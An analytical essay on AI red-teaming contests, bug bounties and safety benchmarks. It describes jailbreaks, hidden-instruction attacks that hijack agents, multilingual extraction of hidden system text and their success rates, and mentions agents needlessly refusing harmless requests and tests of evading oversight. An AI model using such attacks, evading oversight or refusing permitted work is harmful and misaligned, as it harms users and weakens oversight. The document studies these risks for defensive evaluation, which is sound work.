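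Even so, the vast majority of reports were about the content filter. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the audience, since DEF CON attracts people who like to work out how controls can fail. Another possible reason is that few participants read the organisers' advice. Dustin Farley, a participant with experience of finding flaws in websites, missed the opening and recalls in his *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he had to ask the judges what a model card was. He did see the four categories of examples on the event's website (harmful language, malicious use, misinformation and privacy), but these did not mention scuba dives or the Māori.

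The attention to the filter helped the judges discover, while going through the reports, that they had connected it to OLMo in a more permissive way than they intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. OLMo could still ignore that instruction. A broader set of reports might not have exposed this so quickly, but the organisers would have learned more from it about the rest of the card.

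### One bad answer or a systematic flaw

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had found an example of a known type of failure but hadn't shown that it was systematic. One example isn't enough because a model's answers are partly random. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs only 100 attempts, on average, to find a failure.

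Suppose a model card promises that the model refuses 90% of malicious requests. A tester tries 20 different ones. If the promise is true, we should expect two answers that ought to have been refusals, and the chance of getting at least one is

1−0.9^20 = 87.8%

So one bad answer is no evidence against the card, because it is to be expected if the card is right. Six or more bad answers would give the tester a good argument that the card is wrong about requests of this kind, because that would happen only 1.1% of the time if the promise were true.

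This calculation works only if the tester reports every result. Someone who tried 200 requests and reported the 20 worst could make almost any model look broken. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could check for this. Even with full reporting, if 200 testers each tried a different kind of request and the promise held for every kind, about two testers would still find six or more bad answers by luck. The judges could catch these cases by repeating the tests that gave the most striking results, using new prompts.

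Participants could automate much of the repetitive testing with Inspect, a free tool from the UK's AI Safety Institute that runs large sets of prompts. But CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that such tools can't determine which kinds of failure testers should look for.

Asking for a pattern also has a drawback, because it favors failures that happen fairly often. A tester with 100 prompts has almost no chance of documenting a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers. Such a rare failure still matters if the answer tells a patient to take a fatal dose and millions of people use the model. A bounty could make an exception for severe single answers, but then the judges would have to agree on what counts as severe.

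### The rewards change on the first day

After half a day of judging, the organisers rewrote the terms because their rewards didn't suit the people who had turned up.

| | Evidence that the card needs changing | A single bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50 | nothing |
| After the first change | $500 | $50 |
| By the end of the first day | $500 | $50, but nothing for a jailbreak |

They raised the top reward tenfold to encourage more thorough reports. The new $50 tier was for beginners who had found something interesting but would need much longer to show a pattern. The judges went back over existing reports and paid more than 20 of the $50 rewards, mostly for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues write that the tier "opened the floodgates", because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. Jailbreaks became ineligible for the tier within the day.

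The participants were responding sensibly to the prices. For example, a hacker who can produce two jailbreaks an hour, half of which the judges accept, would earn an average of $50 an hour at $50 each. If a thorough report takes the same person ten hours and also has a 50% chance of success, it would earn an average of $25 an hour at $500. Even after the tenfold increase, jailbreaks would pay twice as well. Once jailbreaks pay nothing, the thorough report becomes the better choice. The calculation doesn't include how much harm a failure could do.

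Ending the $50 reward seems to have improved the evidence more than it broadened the topics. A hacker who was good at jailbreaks could still earn $500 by showing that one worked consistently, which was a more natural next step than learning about medical advice or discrimination.

On the second day the organisers also began to require reports in English, because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. A similar problem had come up at a rehearsal for the 2023 event, where one organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions. The 2023 list still included a challenge about harmful behaviour in other languages, which drew 414 conversations. In 2024, the organisers closed that subject halfway through a nominally open event because of who was judging.

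### The security engineer and the policy researcher

McGregor and colleagues describe two participants in detail. One, whom they call the security engineer, is evidently Farley, whose own account gives the same earnings. He began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. He kept going because of the $50 tier. When jailbreaks no longer qualified for it, he stayed up until 3 a.m. running 20 prompts 25 times each, and he learned to use the automated tools the next day.

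Farley earned two rewards of $500, seven of $50 and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, or $2,350 in total. Both of his $500 reports were about getting the model to answer requests it should have refused. One led the organisers to warn in the model card that a certain type of attack could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. Anyone relying on the filter could learn much more from this warning than from another single jailbreak.

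The policy researcher was Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recounts that he too started with a jailbreak and earned a reward for it. After talking to an organiser, he realised that his real target was the model card, which claimed a great deal about what OLMo could do but didn't say whether people should rely on it for legal advice.

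He remembered hearing about a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research, so he asked OLMo for legal help. It readily gave advice, some of it false, and described legislation that did not exist. He submitted eight prompts, but the judges told him he needed 20, so he added 12 more. The organisers changed the card to warn that OLMo was no substitute for a qualified professional, and his report won the prize for best single submission.

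Farley and Shea-Blymyer both changed the documentation. Farley measured a weakness in a defence that everyone already knew was a target. Shea-Blymyer pointed out a whole use that the card had left open, which an ordinary person with a landlord problem could run into without attacking anything.

His finding was not entirely new, because the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that participants hadn't seen. He got the idea from news stories about lawyers misusing chatbots. A risk that has never been in the news can't be found this way. The new warning didn't change OLMo's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues expect it to prevent harm among responsible users, but it can only help people who read model cards, and someone desperate for legal advice is unlikely to read one.

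### What a list guarantees and what an open call allows

The two events differed in many ways besides how topics were chosen, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that a fixed list produces breadth and an open call produces jailbreaks.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Target | Eight anonymous models | One named model with a filter |
| Time | 50 minutes each | Two days |
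| Evidence | A single example | A pattern, for the top reward |
| Reward | Prizes for the top three | Cash for each accepted report |

Any of these differences could have affected which topics people chose. The crowds may have differed too. In 2023 the organisers sponsored 220 students, and more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the Greenwood district of Tulsa came with a community organisation. A fair test would use one group of people, one model and one set of rewards, randomly assign half the group a list of topics and the other half an open call, and compare the number of reports on each topic.

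Legal misinformation received 435 conversations in 2023 because the organisers put it on the list. In 2024 it came up because a participant with a background in policy thought of it and the judges were willing to pay for it. Without him, it might not have come up at all. An open call can reach a subject that no organiser has listed, but whether it does depends on the participants' skills and the payments they are offered.

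Even with a fixed list, skills and prices still influence how much attention each of the organisers' chosen topics gets, as the gap between 2,350 conversations and 191 shows. The organisers could have guaranteed more balance by assigning challenges to participants or limiting the attempts on each one. AI Village's retrospective suggests limiting the length of conversations on the easier challenges, so that people would try more ideas instead of persisting with one.

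For the third event in the series, the organisers planned to pay for a different kind of finding. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* offers bounties to people who show that a model's tests are incomplete or contain errors. Someone could earn a bounty by showing that a safety benchmark leaves out an entire group of users, even if the model turns out to treat that group well.

### Recruiting for breadth

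NIST tried to broaden the range of participants in its autumn 2024 exercise by inviting lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers, but all of them had to work within three fixed scenarios.

Kennedy and colleagues describe a follow-up in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST exercise. This favoured people who had done well on the three original scenarios, although the researchers say the team still had a broad mix of backgrounds and disciplines. Its members tested office software for six categories of risk from a NIST framework and assessed how useful the framework was for red-teaming. The second task let them criticise the list of risks itself, which was not part of the DEF CON contest in 2023.

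Singapore's government recruited red-teaming participants by language and culture. University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set up a challenge because existing red-teaming focused mostly on the West. The first round, in late 2024, looked for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, with participants from nine countries. Someone from outside a country might not recognise an insulting stereotype about one of its ethnic groups, so the choice of participants affected which failures they could notice.

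The second round, in January 2026, moved from bias to leaks of confidential data. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), partner institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 people with backgrounds including computing, linguistics and sociology. They had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, in English and in a language of their own country. The report groups the attacks into four types. Its success rates are shares of all attempts, unlike the 2023 figures, which were for submissions.

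| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences between languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting how the system processes text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social and cultural pressure | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Misleading context | 46.3% | 47.3% |

An English-only test would have overestimated the third type of attack and badly underestimated the second. Testing one more language wouldn't have been enough either, because the Vietnamese team solved its easy challenges within half an hour, but its approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. In the most extreme example, from IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), getting the hidden text took 58 techniques and more than an hour in English but only one simple question in Khmer.

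The applications ran on two fairly small open models, and the gap may be narrower on the strongest commercial ones. The seven challenges were also the same in both languages, so people who had solved one in either language could have had a head start on it in the other. Even so, the difference for the second type is large, and nobody would have seen it without participants who spoke the languages.

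The scoring in Singapore also encouraged participants to leave crowded problems for neglected ones, because the first person to solve a challenge received the most points and its value fell as others solved it. At DEF CON in 2024, the twentieth jailbreak had paid the same $50 as the first. Participants in Singapore could still choose only among seven versions of the same risk.

That narrowness made the judging easy. The organisers only had to check whether a participant had submitted the correct hidden text, so they could score attacks in a dozen regional languages without a panel that spoke them all. They could not use this method to judge a chatbot that gives a Lao farmer bad advice about pesticides. They would need a participant who recognises the mistake and a judge who knows both Lao and farming.

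## Cash prizes for attacks on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Checking what an AI agent did is almost as easy as checking for the hidden text in Singapore's contest, because an agent leaves a record of every message it sends and every file it deletes. This may be one reason organisers have put so much prize money into attacks on agents. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading AI developers, has run several large contests of this kind on its website, Arena.

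### What earned money in 2025

For about a month in March and April 2025, people competed to make AI agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers picked all 44 scenarios by hand. For example, participants had to make a medical clerk reveal another patient's records, or a sales agent charge ten times the legal maximum for insulin.

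The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes. The table, based on Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, shows how the $171,800 was split. A break is a successful attack, and a behaviour is a rule violation that participants had to produce.

| What earned money | Prize pool |
|---|---|
| A high place on the leaderboards for most breaks | $86,000 |
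| Each break, as a share of a common pool | $45,000 |
| Being the first to break a model on all of a week's behaviours | $25,800 |
| Showing that agents refuse harmless requests | $10,000 |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 |

On the leaderboards, breaking the same model on the same behaviour a second time earned nothing, so participants had a reason to move on to other behaviours or models. At the 2024 OLMo bounty, by contrast, participants could for a while collect $50 for one jailbreak after another. The leaderboards' prize for breaking a model on all of a week's behaviours also discouraged people from skipping the hardest one.

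These rules spread effort across the organisers' list but did not weight attacks by severity. Making an agent speak French against its instructions counted for as much as making it leak medical records, so participants had reason to start with whichever was easier.

The $10,000 for needless refusals was only 6% of the money, but it covered failures that a contest about attacks would otherwise miss. For example, an AI clerk might refuse to tell patients about their own prescriptions, which testers can discover without attacking it.

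Software judged the clearest cases by checking the agent's actions. Three AI models voted on the others. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to human experts at the UK institute. Some entries still satisfied the judges without doing what the organisers intended. One passed the French test with a single word repeated 100 times. Participants had reason to appeal only against wrong rejections, so the errors that remained probably inflated the success rate.

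Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when participants typed them directly to the agent, and in 27.1% when participants hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a CV. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives a lower rate, 3.4%, probably because one session could include many attempts.

### The 2026 contest and its random aliases

Gray Swan's next big agent contest dealt only with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The prize pool was $40,000, or about 15 cents per chat. The average is this low because contests don't pay for most failed attacks.

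Anthropic proposed the contest. Gray Swan designed its 41 scenarios with the UK institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, all of which had models in the contest.

To guard against one selection bias, the organisers hid the models' real names from participants, many of whom might otherwise have chosen the most famous model or one with a reputation for being easy to break. People also tend to stick with a menu's default, so the site gave the models random aliases for each participant, sorted them alphabetically by alias and selected the first one. Every model therefore had about the same chance of being a given person's default.

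This seems to have worked fairly well. Most models attracted 130 to 160 participants, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. Participants could still switch models once they learned which alias was easy to break. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest, received 19,600 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest, received 12,000.

The aliases could not affect which risks were on the list. Nobody could win money for showing that an agent gives worse service to people who write in poor English, because the organisers hadn't made that a target.

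The organisers also decided what counted as a successful attack. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. This was reasonable because people often read only an agent's final answer, but it changed the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in roughly half of those, so attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. Opus met the other criteria in only about a quarter of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, so it must have carried out that action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the contest's definition, but about eight times as vulnerable if we count only harmful actions.

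### Fifty people made most of the attempts

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the contest mostly tested attacks that those 50 people thought of. They averaged nearly 4,800 chats each, compared with about 79 each for everyone else.

The number of successful attacks overstates their variety. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by wording, the largest group contained 63 near-copies, all written by one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Paying for each new combination of model and behaviour rewards attackers for reusing one versatile template.

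Participants could choose freely among the scenarios, and the researchers say that effort was uneven. The margins of error give a rough estimate of how attempts were distributed, because a margin shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, there were about 90,000 attempts on agents that use tools such as email, 85,000 on coding agents and 38,000 on agents that operate a computer screen. The sum is less than the full total, perhaps because it leaves out a pilot round. Each kind of agent received an average of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 attempts per scenario, so no kind was badly neglected, though almost everyone may have avoided a particular scenario.

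Even splitting attempts equally among scenarios would leave some attacks undiscovered. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If participants had divided their 12,000 attempts on it equally, each scenario would have received 324. With that many attempts, there is a 96% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one attempt in 100, but only a 28% chance for one that occurs in one in 1,000. Some of the 24 scenarios with no recorded failure could easily have one that participants didn't find.

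The contest's choices also affect later tests, because the organisers built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks. It includes 344 that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that worked on Opus 4.5, because so few attacks on Opus succeeded. Attacks that worked on Opus, the strongest model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus. A benchmark made mostly of attacks on weaker models will therefore make a strong model look safer than a benchmark made of attacks on strong ones.

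### A bigger prize and fewer people who can win it

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched Arena with $300,000 in prizes, its largest pool so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. The contest again focused on instructions hidden in outside content, with new scenarios each week.

Other organisers have chosen similar targets. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 contest in August in which players manipulate AI agents. The interest makes sense because hijacked agents can do serious damage, but organisers probably also choose these targets because the attacks are easy to judge.

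The move to agents has changed who can take part. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill, and he says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The new site offers beginner challenges and training certificates to help newcomers catch up. If these don't work, the contests will lose people like the lawyer, who might notice failures that security engineers overlook.

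### What OpenAI pays outsiders to find

A company can keep a bounty open all year, whereas a contest ends after a few weeks. OpenAI has run three kinds of bounty since 2023, with very different scopes and rewards.

| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty, as of November 2026 | Flaws in OpenAI's software and systems | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Biology bounty, July 2025 | One jailbreak that gets answers to ten set questions | $25,000 |
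| Safety bounty, March 2026 | Mainly hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets and evasion of account controls | $7,500 |

OpenAI's security bounty started in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports the increase to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that under the latest terms, an ordinary critical flaw earns up to $30,000 before bonuses.

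OpenAI paid nothing for model safety issues in its first bounty and told researchers to report them through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a fair description of many harmful behaviours.

The biology bounty did pay for jailbreaks, but only within a narrow test. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the full $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt worked on all ten questions. OpenAI could give a smaller award to someone who managed nine. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Secrecy is reasonable when an answer could help someone make a weapon, but it prevents outsiders from seeing what the test covered.

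With its safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of some harms that are not conventional security flaws. Jailbreaks remain outside its scope, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns about particular harms. OpenAI may also accept other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A report that a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user more isolated would be unlikely to qualify, because the harm develops slowly and has no known specific fix. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn at the news site DIGIT. OpenAI offers more than thirteen times as much for an exceptional security flaw.

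One condition excludes rare failures. A report about instructions that hijack another person's agent qualifies only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. This makes the flaw easier for OpenAI's staff to reproduce. They have at least a 97% chance of doing so within five tries, whereas a flaw that appears 1% of the time would take 299 tries for a 95% chance. But a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker. If a million agents read a web page containing such an attack, it would hijack about 10,000 of them.

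### Where a bounty hunter's time goes

At DEF CON in 2024, single jailbreaks could pay better per hour than thorough reports. The gap can be much wider between hijacking an agent and documenting a slow harm. Suppose a researcher could spend 25 hours on an agent hijack with a 25% chance of earning $7,500, for an expected $75 an hour. Investigating whether a chatbot deepens depression over several months might take the same researcher 500 hours of following users and comparing them with people who don't use the chatbot. With a 5% chance of earning the same $7,500, the expected pay is 75 cents an hour. The company would have to offer $750,000 for the depression study to match the hijack's expected hourly pay.

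These numbers are invented, but the gap is realistic. Harms that build up slowly take longer to study, and the evidence for them is easier to dispute. The same is true of harms spread thinly over many people. For example, a slight bias in advice about job applications shows up only across thousands of answers. People also have motives besides money. In 2025 Gray Swan also offered its top ten participants fast-tracked job interviews. Some people investigate a risk because it has hurt someone they know, and a bounty that pays well for other things does little to help them.

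In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found that discoveries in software bounty programmes slow down after launch, even though later bugs pay more on average, and that new programmes draw researchers away from older ones. OpenAI's first bounty also started fast, with 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to Pringle (2023) in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*.

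The slowdown may be weaker for AI models. Fixing a software bug usually removes it for good and leaves the harder ones, whereas retraining a model can miss part of a weakness or introduce another. Hunters can also search each new model for weaknesses. In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, but many were near-copies of earlier attacks, so the count doesn't show how quickly people would run out of new weaknesses.

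New programmes probably attract hunters in AI as they do elsewhere, and companies add to the attraction. Gray Swan releases new behaviours every week during a contest, and Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will set aside extra bonuses for testing newly launched features. Companies have good reason to want new features tested quickly, but a harm that takes six months of use to develop will appear after most of the hunters have moved on.

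### When reports are cheap to write

AI has made it much easier to produce bug reports, whether or not the bugs are real. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-written reports, according to Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

More reports can lead to fewer confirmed flaws, even if AI also finds real ones, because people can only judge reports so fast. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a week. It used to receive 40, of which ten were real, and it confirmed all ten. Now it receives 400, of which 20 are real. If it checks 40 at random, it will confirm about two.

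A team can do better than choosing reports at random by picking those that look most promising, but this adds another stage of selection. The team might favour people with a good record, which disadvantages a nurse who has never filed a report, or it might favour reports that come with working proof. Pogorelec describes both incentives in OpenAI's current scheme, which gives larger bonuses to loyal participants and multiplies the reward for high-quality reports. Both are sensible for software flaws, where a good demonstration can be enough to prove the flaw. If a team applied them to harmful advice or slow psychological effects, it would leave the reports that are hardest to prove until last.

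AI can also help with the checking. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce software flaws and test fixes. This should work best where a program can confirm the result, such as whether an attack opened a locked file. Judging whether advice to a patient was dangerous still takes medical knowledge, and the AI judges in the 2025 contest made mistakes on much simpler questions.

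### Sharing reports between companies

Software companies have long had procedures for telling each other about flaws before the public finds out. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI published in October for handling software flaws discovered by AI. The plan draws on experience with the programming language PHP. Under it, the people who maintain the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first.

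Models from several companies may share a weakness, leaving no single company responsible for fixing it. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 often worked on rival companies' models too. After the 2026 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes. A company could therefore remain unaware of an attack that had worked on a rival's model and would also work on its own.

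*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. A standard form would make duplicates easier to spot, which would help with the flood of reports. The broader programmes would let people report failures that today's bounties exclude.

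*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes adding an independent panel to settle disputes over whether a report counts. The company that made the model usually decides this, and it may have to pay if it accepts the report. A panel would remove that conflict of interest, but it would need experts in many fields and could soon have a backlog.

None of this would make a 500-hour investigation profitable. It would help most with failures people come across in their ordinary work. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose has already done the hard part by recognising the mistake, and would need only a few minutes to report it to someone required to read the report.

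## Expert curation: what 195,000 benchmark questions ask about

A pharmacist can report bad advice only after a chatbot has given it. Benchmarks are supposed to catch such failures earlier. Testers may reuse a benchmark for years, so a risk its expert writers left out can be missing from many tests.

The European Union has produced a list that researchers can check benchmarks against. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning serious harms that could spread through society. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers who follow the Code must look for any systemic risks, but must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. The Code also lists 13 capabilities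 and nine tendencies of models that could contribute to such harms.

### Sorting the questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well popular benchmarks cover those 22 categories. They chose five benchmarks that appeared in public reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, excluding those on coding and mathematics as having little to do with safety. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set of very hard questions would cover the categories better. Together, the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

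At a minute per question, sorting them all by hand would take about 3,250 hours, so the researchers used an AI model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and tendency that each one tests. Three models then labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

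kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because very few of the questions test any capability on the list, so a model that always answered "none" would usually be right. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

It then labelled all 194,955 questions. The table shows the share of each benchmark's questions that received each of the three most common labels. Hallucination means presenting false or unsupported information as fact. A question can have several labels, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

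| Benchmark | Questions | Hallucination | Unreliable performance | Discriminatory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 115,700 | 76.6% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 58,492 | 6.9% | 1.4% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 83.0% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 35.8% | 73.3% | 0.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 0.3% |
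| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 790 | 93.4% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Average of the six | | 61.6% | 31.2% | 17.2% |

Prandi and colleagues describe the averages as shares of the questions relevant to the Code, but their counts give these figures only if we divide by all the questions.

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and coming into conflict with them. Several others had almost none. Gemini found five questions about autonomy, 15 about seeking power, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 about cyber attacks.

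### What counts as a question about hallucination

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, supplied 83% of the hallucination questions. The sorting counts factual questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. But picking the wrong date for a treaty is different from inventing a court case for someone who is about to rely on it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this, and single out TruthfulQA's 738 questions as the ones designed to draw out falsehoods. The benchmarks therefore contain far more questions that check whether a model gets an answer right than questions that examine how it makes things up.

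The labels for Humanity's Last Exam are harder to believe. Gemini matched 1,852 of its questions to hallucination, 1,852 to a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 to unreliable performance. It seems to have given the same three labels to nearly three-quarters of the exam. Prandi and colleagues conclude that harmful use is a high priority in this benchmark, but a labelling error seems more likely, because a hard academic question doesn't normally give a model anything harmful to do. The experts' sample contained only 30 questions from this exam, so even a consistent mistake would have had little effect on kappa.

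The sample also doesn't measure how well Gemini recognises rare topics. If Gemini's count of 31 cyber questions is right, the sample had only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. For the five empty categories, the experts probably had no examples to compare. The zeros are still believable, since nobody would expect an exam in 57 school and professional subjects to test whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors. Testing that usually means giving the model a task and some tools and watching what it does.

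### How the choice of benchmarks and categories changes the gaps

Without BBQ, the average share of questions about bias falls from 17.2% to 2.1%, and hallucination rises from 61.6% to 72.6%. An average of six benchmarks will always be this sensitive to which ones are included. The researchers' own list of tests in company reports also includes a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had used this test, but it isn't among the six. Adding even 100 of its questions would have raised the count for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from 17 to 117.

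The total is inflated too. MMLU's standard public download contains 99,842 extra questions for training models, along with 15,858 for testing and related uses. These add up to exactly 115,700, so the researchers evidently counted the training questions. Testers therefore don't normally run about half of the 194,955 questions. The averages are less affected because they give each benchmark equal weight.

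How the categories are grouped makes an even bigger difference. Prandi and colleagues sorted them under the Code's four main risks using their own judgement, because the Code doesn't say which belongs where. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber attacks and 0.4% for loss of control. But they put hallucination and bias under manipulation, and only 642 questions have the label for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. If only those counted, coverage of manipulation would drop to 0.3%, the lowest of the four. The 88.2% also isn't a true share of questions, because a question with two of the labels counts twice.

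According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), negotiators disagreed about whether the Code's list should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other harms, and the four risks they settled on hardly mention fundamental rights. If the list had started from rights, BBQ's questions about stereotypes would count as coverage of a central risk, and there might be gaps in areas such as privacy, which isn't one of the Code's 22 categories.

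Question counts are also a poor measure of effort. A researcher can download thousands of old exam questions in a minute, but a team might need months to build a single realistic test of whether an agent would sabotage its own monitoring. The counts are not weighted by how severe each failure would be, either.

The empty categories matter more than the large share for hallucination, because a tester who relied on these six benchmarks would have no chance of seeing failures in those categories. The large share isn't necessarily a problem. Questions about one risk displace questions about another only if they compete for the same money or staff time, and multiple-choice questions are cheap to run. Deleting 50,000 exam questions would make the percentages look more balanced without testing anything new.

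### Tests of control outside the six

Other public benchmarks do test for loss of control. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues found enough of them to build a scoreboard around the Code's four risks, using 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). It isn't surprising that they found more than Prandi and colleagues, because they looked for benchmarks that fit the risks instead of starting from what companies reported. They still describe the coverage as uneven.

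Tests for agents have also filled some of the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks and finds that most risk categories are now the main focus of at least one. Nine deal mainly with groups of AI agents, a subject close to two of the categories that were empty in 2025. But all nine run in closed test environments with limited tools, and only two measure both safety and usefulness. None of the 40 checks whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which could easily happen in ordinary use.

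Companies also run tests they don't publish. Prandi and colleagues point out that some commission confidential work from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks, that companies base real decisions on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. So a public count can't show that nobody tests a model's ability to evade oversight, only that outsiders have little information if they want to check.

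### A grid of known and unknown risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks that deal with safety broadly, including bias and privacy, and so avoids the problem of relying on six. It places each benchmark in a grid by whether testers are aware of the risk and whether researchers understand it.

| | Researchers understand the risk | Researchers don't yet understand it |
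|---|---|---|
| Safety testers are aware of it | 170 benchmarks, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 33, such as a search for new kinds of jailbreak |
| Safety testers are not aware of it | 5, such as tests of how models cope with unfamiliar data | 2, such as a simulation that reveals unexpected behaviour in groups of agents |

The top left box holds 81% of the benchmarks. These test risks that researchers defined in advance, usually with questions they also wrote in advance. The bottom left box covers problems that specialists in other areas have documented but safety testers have mostly ignored, including extra harm to vulnerable groups. Benchmarks in the bottom right box allow for behaviour nobody had predicted.

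The imbalance comes partly from the definition of a benchmark. Yu and colleagues searched for papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, along with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". Creating a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule generally requires knowing what to look for, and people who explore a model without a plan are less likely to call their work a benchmark. The 81% is good evidence about benchmarks, but the share would probably be lower for safety testing as a whole.

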